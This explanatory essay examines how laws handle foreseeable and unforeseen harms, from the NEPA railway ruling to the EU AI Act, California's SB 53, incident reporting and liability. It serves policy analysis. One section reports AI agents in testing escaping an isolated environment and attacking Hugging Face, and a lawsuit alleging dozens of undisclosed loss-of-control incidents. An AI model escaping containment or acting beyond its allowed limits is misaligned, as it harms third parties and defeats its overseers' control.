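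In *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*, the Supreme Court reversed that ruling by 8 votes to 0. Justice Brett Kavanaugh wrote for a majority of five. In his introduction, reproduced in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Supreme Court Narrows Scope of NEPA Review* (2025), he held that the Board had to address the effects of the railway but not those of drilling and refining, which were separate projects. Bloomberg Law notes that "reasonable foreseeability" alone is no longer enough to bring a separate project's effects into the statement. Kavanaugh also told courts to respect an agency's choice of where to draw a "manageable line". He left unclear whether NEPA excludes such effects altogether or lets agencies choose to leave them out.

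A cutoff makes good practical sense, because a railway contributes to almost everything people do with its cargo and an agency has to stop somewhere. Impact statements had averaged more than 600 pages and taken four to five years, and in 2023 Congress set general limits of 150 pages and two years. Justice Sonia Sotomayor and two colleagues agreed with the result on the narrower ground that the Board was not responsible for harms from other people's use of the oil, since it had no legal power to reject a railway because of them.

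But the extra drilling was the purpose of the railway, so it was hardly an obscure side effect. In The Regulatory Review's *A Missed Opportunity to Clarify NEPA Law*, the law professor Daniel Farber objects that the Board readily followed the same chain of causes when it counted the benefits of an oil boom. Suppose the railway itself would bring gains of 10 and harms of 5, and the extra oil gains of 30 and harms of 40.

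| What the agency counts | Calculation | Balance |
|---|---|---|
| All gains and all harms | 40 − 45 | −5 |
| Only the railway's own gains and harms | 10 − 5 | +5 |
| All gains, but only the railway's own harms | 40 − 5 | +35 |

A cutoff can therefore change an agency's verdict even when applied consistently, and it distorts the verdict much more when applied only to harms. Kavanaugh blamed NEPA for making railways, wind turbines and data centres fewer and more expensive. He cited no evidence, and Farber describes the research on whether NEPA causes delays as mixed. The critical essay adds that agencies often choose to reduce a harm after having to describe it.

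The law left out effects that everyone had already foreseen, so a better forecast would not have changed the Board's duty. The same limit now applies to AI data centres. News From The States' *Data center project proposed on federal land gets sent back* (2026) reports that the first commercial data centre on US public land must have its own environmental review. The review has to cover the site, but the agency could probably leave out a power station that another company builds elsewhere to supply the data centre.

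### The EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 uses foreseeability in two places. One is its rules for "high-risk" uses of AI, such as hiring staff or marking exams. Makers of these systems must assess known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks from "reasonably foreseeable misuse", such as a manager accepting every recommendation without reading it. These duties were due to begin in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them by up to 16 months for uses like hiring and marking exams.

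The other place is in the rules for general-purpose models, such as those that run chatbots. These rules have applied since August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them with fines a year later. Companies with the most advanced models must assess and reduce "systemic risks". A systemic risk meets three conditions:

1. It is specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models.
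2. It has a significant impact on the EU market, either because the models reach so many people or because of "actual or reasonably foreseeable" harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.
3. It can spread on a large scale through the companies and products that use the models.

The Act presumes that a model is advanced enough if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The second condition includes the word "actual", so a harm that nobody could have foreseen can become a systemic risk once it happens, and the definition does not depend on a complete list. But it covers such a harm only after people have suffered it and somebody has noticed.

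A voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives companies one way to show they are obeying these rules. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed all of it, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign. Companies that follow the safety chapter must always assess four named risks: help with making chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; loss of human control over AI; large cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people.

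Under the Code's procedure for all other risks, the company lists what its model might do, using published research, records of past incidents and experience with similar models. It then examines each risk and decides which ones are systemic. A risk is more likely to count as systemic if the harm would develop quickly, set off further harms or be hard to reverse. The Code therefore takes some account of indirect effects and of Collingridge's concern about how hard correction can be.

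This approach is better than a fixed list, which would go out of date, or a general duty, which would let a company ignore the best-known dangers. Its weakness is that the company itself decides which unnamed risks are systemic, even though each one it finds means more work for it. Its staff will also tend to start from published lists, like those the AI Risk Repository combines, and miss much of what those lists missed.

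Only some of the effects that people had observed by late 2026 might fit the definition. Emotional reliance and delusions could qualify because the Code mentions public mental health as an area to consider, although nobody in 2022 would have known from such a heading what to look for. Higher memory prices almost certainly fall outside the definition, because they come from companies buying hardware, not from anything a model can do. Falling enrolment in computer science and the burden on code reviewers would also be hard to fit in.

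Companies' assessments are likely to miss the combined effects of all their models, because each company has to assess only its own. They are also likely to miss changes in people's values, because the definition covers only negative effects and a company can leave out such a change by saying that it is not clearly bad.

### California's law and its lawsuit

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, covers much less. It requires the largest AI developers to publish how they assess and reduce "catastrophic risk". The law defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve a model giving expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human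 oversight, or evading control.

The words "single incident" exclude most social effects. Suppose a billion people use a chatbot, and each year it contributes to serious self-harm by one user in a million. That would be 1,000 people a year, but in separate incidents, none of which would come near the threshold.

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from an isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in November. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the state alleges violations of its Unfair Competition Law and wants the court to end a public nuisance, meaning an interference with rights that a community shares. These laws are older than SB 53 and were not written for AI, but their wording is so general that a state can try to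 use them against a harm that no legislator had listed.

The dispute is partly about whether OpenAI could have foreseen the attack. Wells (2026), in *California AG Accuses OpenAI of Misleading and Endangering the Public*, a report for The Wall Street Journal, explains that the state considers it foreseeable because OpenAI's testing of its models was flawed and lacked proper oversight. Bonta called the attack "the predictable result" of a culture that put growth ahead of safety. Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, reports that OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the suit seemed to single out the company over a challenge every major AI lab has identified. That may be a fair complaint about unequal treatment, but it could help the state's case on foreseeability, since OpenAI could hardly have been surprised by a danger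 that every lab already knew about.

Much will depend on dates, because only incidents before the attack can count as warnings. The complaint alleges that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. Fortune reported in October that most of the first 19 cases OpenAI published came from May or June, which supports the state's argument. But faults that seemed minor in June could look like clear warnings to the court in hindsight.

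### Tools that do not need a complete list

Regulators and companies also have tools that can work against harms nobody has named, but most of these tools handle accidents much better than slow social change.

| Tool | Example | Accidents | Slow social change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting | Reports to California within 15 days | Detects them if companies look and report honestly | Detects almost none, because there is no single event to report |
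| Monitoring after release | Checks on users under the EU Code | Detects many | Detects some changes among users, but few among other people |
| Staged release | OpenAI's reviews before staff use and before release | Detects some while few people are exposed | Detects little, because too few people are using the product |
| Power to halt or withdraw | OpenAI's system for stopping its models | Limits the damage | Often comes too late |
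| Liability | The suits by California and Florida | Gives companies a reason to look | Works only if victims can show the cause |

Companies that follow the EU Code have between 2 and 15 days to report a serious incident, depending on the harm. SB 53 requires companies to report within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. In November 2026, six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, promising to share alerts about serious incidents. The Next Web reported that the agreement sets no deadlines and no common limits on risk, and that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

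An alert can help another company find the same fault in its own systems. But a gradual change, such as students choosing other subjects, would not prompt anyone to send one. A duty to report can also discourage a company from looking for problems, since it only has to report those it finds. Regulators can reduce this disincentive by requiring companies to look for problems as well as report them, and by letting outsiders look too. The Paris Call's signatories promised outside testing only "where appropriate".

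A company can see what its users type and how long they stay, so it may notice emotional reliance before anyone else does. It cannot see effects on people who do not use its product, such as higher phone prices. Finding those effects requires public statistics and regular surveys. The American enrolment figures, for example, came from an organisation that collects them every year for other reasons.

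Surveys must also be large to detect a small change. If *p* is the share of people who have some problem and *d* is the change to detect, each of two surveys needs roughly

*n* = 16 × *p*(1 − *p*)/*d*²

people to have an 80 percent chance of finding the change by the usual statistical standard. Suppose 20 percent of adults are lonely and chatbots raise the figure to 21 percent. Each survey would then need about 16 × 0.2 × 0.8/0.01² = 25,600 people. In a country with 250 million adults, that one point would mean 2.5 million more lonely people. The first survey has to take place before the product spreads, and even a clear rise would not prove that chatbots had caused it. If companies pay for all the research, as they did with leaded petrol, they may also influence the conclusions.

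Each OpenAI model must pass one review before it moves from research to use by staff and another before release, according to the company's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026). OpenAI also requires a "safety case", an argument backed by evidence that the model is safe enough for the next stage. Such reviews can stop a model that attacks other computers, but they are less likely to reveal how a model affects lonely teenagers, since a company's staff include few of them.

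OpenAI says that a central system can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. That is fast enough to limit many accidents, if somebody notices the problem and gives the order. In the EU, the Commission can require a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Neither measure works well on models that people have already downloaded.

Social effects can also make an AI model harder to withdraw. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o in August 2025, many users complained that they had lost a companion, and the company restored the model for paying customers within days. Turning off a model also does not restore the friendships or skills that its users had neglected.

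**Liability.** Making companies pay for harm encourages them to look for dangers that regulators have not thought of. California Attorney General's Office's *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) argues that the public should not have to bear the cost of protecting itself from OpenAI's experiments. The incentive depends on how likely the victims are to prove their case:

expected payment = harm × chance that victims prove the cause and win

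Suppose a company could spend $10 to prevent $100 of harm. If victims have a 60 percent chance of winning in court, the company can expect to pay $60, so prevention saves money. If they have a 5 percent chance, it can expect to pay $5, so it saves money by letting the harm happen. Victims are more likely to win if they can trace the harm to its cause. Hugging Face could trace an intrusion to particular computers, but a parent in 1950 could not have shown that leaded petrol had lowered a child's intelligence.

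California is asking for $2,500 for each violation by each of two defendants. If the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each defendant, the penalties would total only $400,000, though it could count violations differently. The state also wants restitution, any profits from the alleged violations, and orders to change how the company works, and the orders may matter more than the penalties.

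Some states are trying to use liability law against harms that develop more slowly. Florida's complaint against OpenAI has ten counts, two of them for product liability, and alleges that ChatGPT creates a great danger of addiction, according to The Next Web's *Florida becomes the first state to sue OpenAI*. Florida will have to show that ChatGPT caused the harm, which researchers have found difficult even in controlled studies.

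EU countries must apply new product liability rules from 9 December 2026. The rules cover software and medically recognised psychological harm, and victims do not have to prove negligence. But in most cases a maker can avoid liability by proving that the scientific knowledge of the time could not have revealed the defect. People who suffered an unforeseeable harm would then bear the loss themselves.

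### Do laws have unlisted effects too?

People also adapt to a law, so its effects may be as hard to list as those of a machine. Devins, Koppl and colleagues (2015) go further in *Against Design* and conclude that nobody can design a legal institution to produce the results they want. Their argument extends co-author Stuart Kauffman's point about the screwdriver. Lawyers, officials and businesses treat a law as a tool, and nobody can state in advance all the uses they will find for it.

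The main example is the Commerce Clause of the US Constitution, which lets Congress regulate trade between the states. In the 1960s, judges accepted new, broader interpretations of the clause to support civil rights laws that helped African Americans. Those interpretations later provided legal support for the Controlled Substances Act of 1970, which the government has used disproportionately against African Americans, imprisoning many of them.

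Devins and colleagues also think lawmakers must choose between simple rules, which people can easily get around, and broad ones, which leave officials to decide who has broken them. The EU's AI Act has both problems to some degree. A company might stay below the threshold of 10^25 operations by finding a more efficient way to train an equally capable model. The Commission can still declare that such a model poses systemic risks, but companies then have to guess what it will decide.

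The law professor Calabresi, in *Friedrich A. Hayek, the U.S. Constitution, and Institutional Design*, argues that the specific parts of the Constitution still work as its framers planned. Each state sends two senators to Washington, and the president must be at least 35. Only vague clauses, such as the one on commerce, have developed in unplanned ways. If he is right, a precise duty to report an incident within 15 days should keep working as planned for longer than a duty to consider "society as a whole".

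Levinson (2016) also responded to the article, in *On the Inevitability of “Constitutional Design”*. He presumed that its authors "cannot really be arguing that all design is impossible", as quoted in *Still Against Design*, by Devins, Koppl and colleagues. *Still Against Design* answers both critics by distinguishing a rule from its function. Alexander Hamilton, one of the Constitution's early defenders, expected the Senate to restrain factions. Each state still has two senators, but the paper argues that this rule now helps small states obtain a disproportionate share of federal spending, and so encourages factions.

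This distinction is useful for AI laws because companies may go on filing reports within 15 days while learning to describe incidents in ways that reveal little. But it does not show that laws cannot be designed to work as intended. The presidential age limit still does what its drafters wanted, and someone in the 1960s could have predicted that Congress would use a wider power for other purposes, even if not for this particular one. Lawmakers who know that a rule will have some unexpected uses can still have good reason to prefer it to no rule.

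The economist Smith gives planning a smaller role in *Design Is the Source of Variation; Selection Is the Filter*. Inventors and companies design many things, and customers decide which survive. Henry Ford designed the Model T, but its success depended on buyers who could have chosen steam or electric cars. On this view, designers need not foresee the results, because the market removes the failures.

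Smith treats profit as a sign that a product adds more value than it costs. That holds only if the company pays for the harm it does. Leaded petrol was profitable for decades because much of the harm fell on other people's children. A market therefore cannot filter out a harm that neither buyers nor sellers pay for, or one that they have not noticed.

Devins and colleagues would rather let many people try different rules and learn from the results. They cite a study by Margaret Eppstein and colleagues that compared randomised trials with teams that shared their experience, as ways of improving medical treatment. The trials did slightly better when each part of a treatment acted independently, but the teams did better when the parts interacted. Applied to AI, this reasoning would favour letting the EU, California and other governments try different laws and compare the results. The governments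 would learn less about harms that cross borders, and they would have to agree on what to measure.

The co-authors admit that they cannot offer a detailed plan, since any plan would be another design, but they quote Thomas Jefferson's view that laws must change as people's knowledge and circumstances change. AI laws already provide for some revision. The European Commission must check each year whether to add to the EU's lists of high-risk uses and banned practices. By January 2027, a California state agency must make the first of its yearly recommendations about which models and developers the state's law covers. The agency does not have to consider whether harm that builds up over thousands of separate incidents should count as catastrophic.
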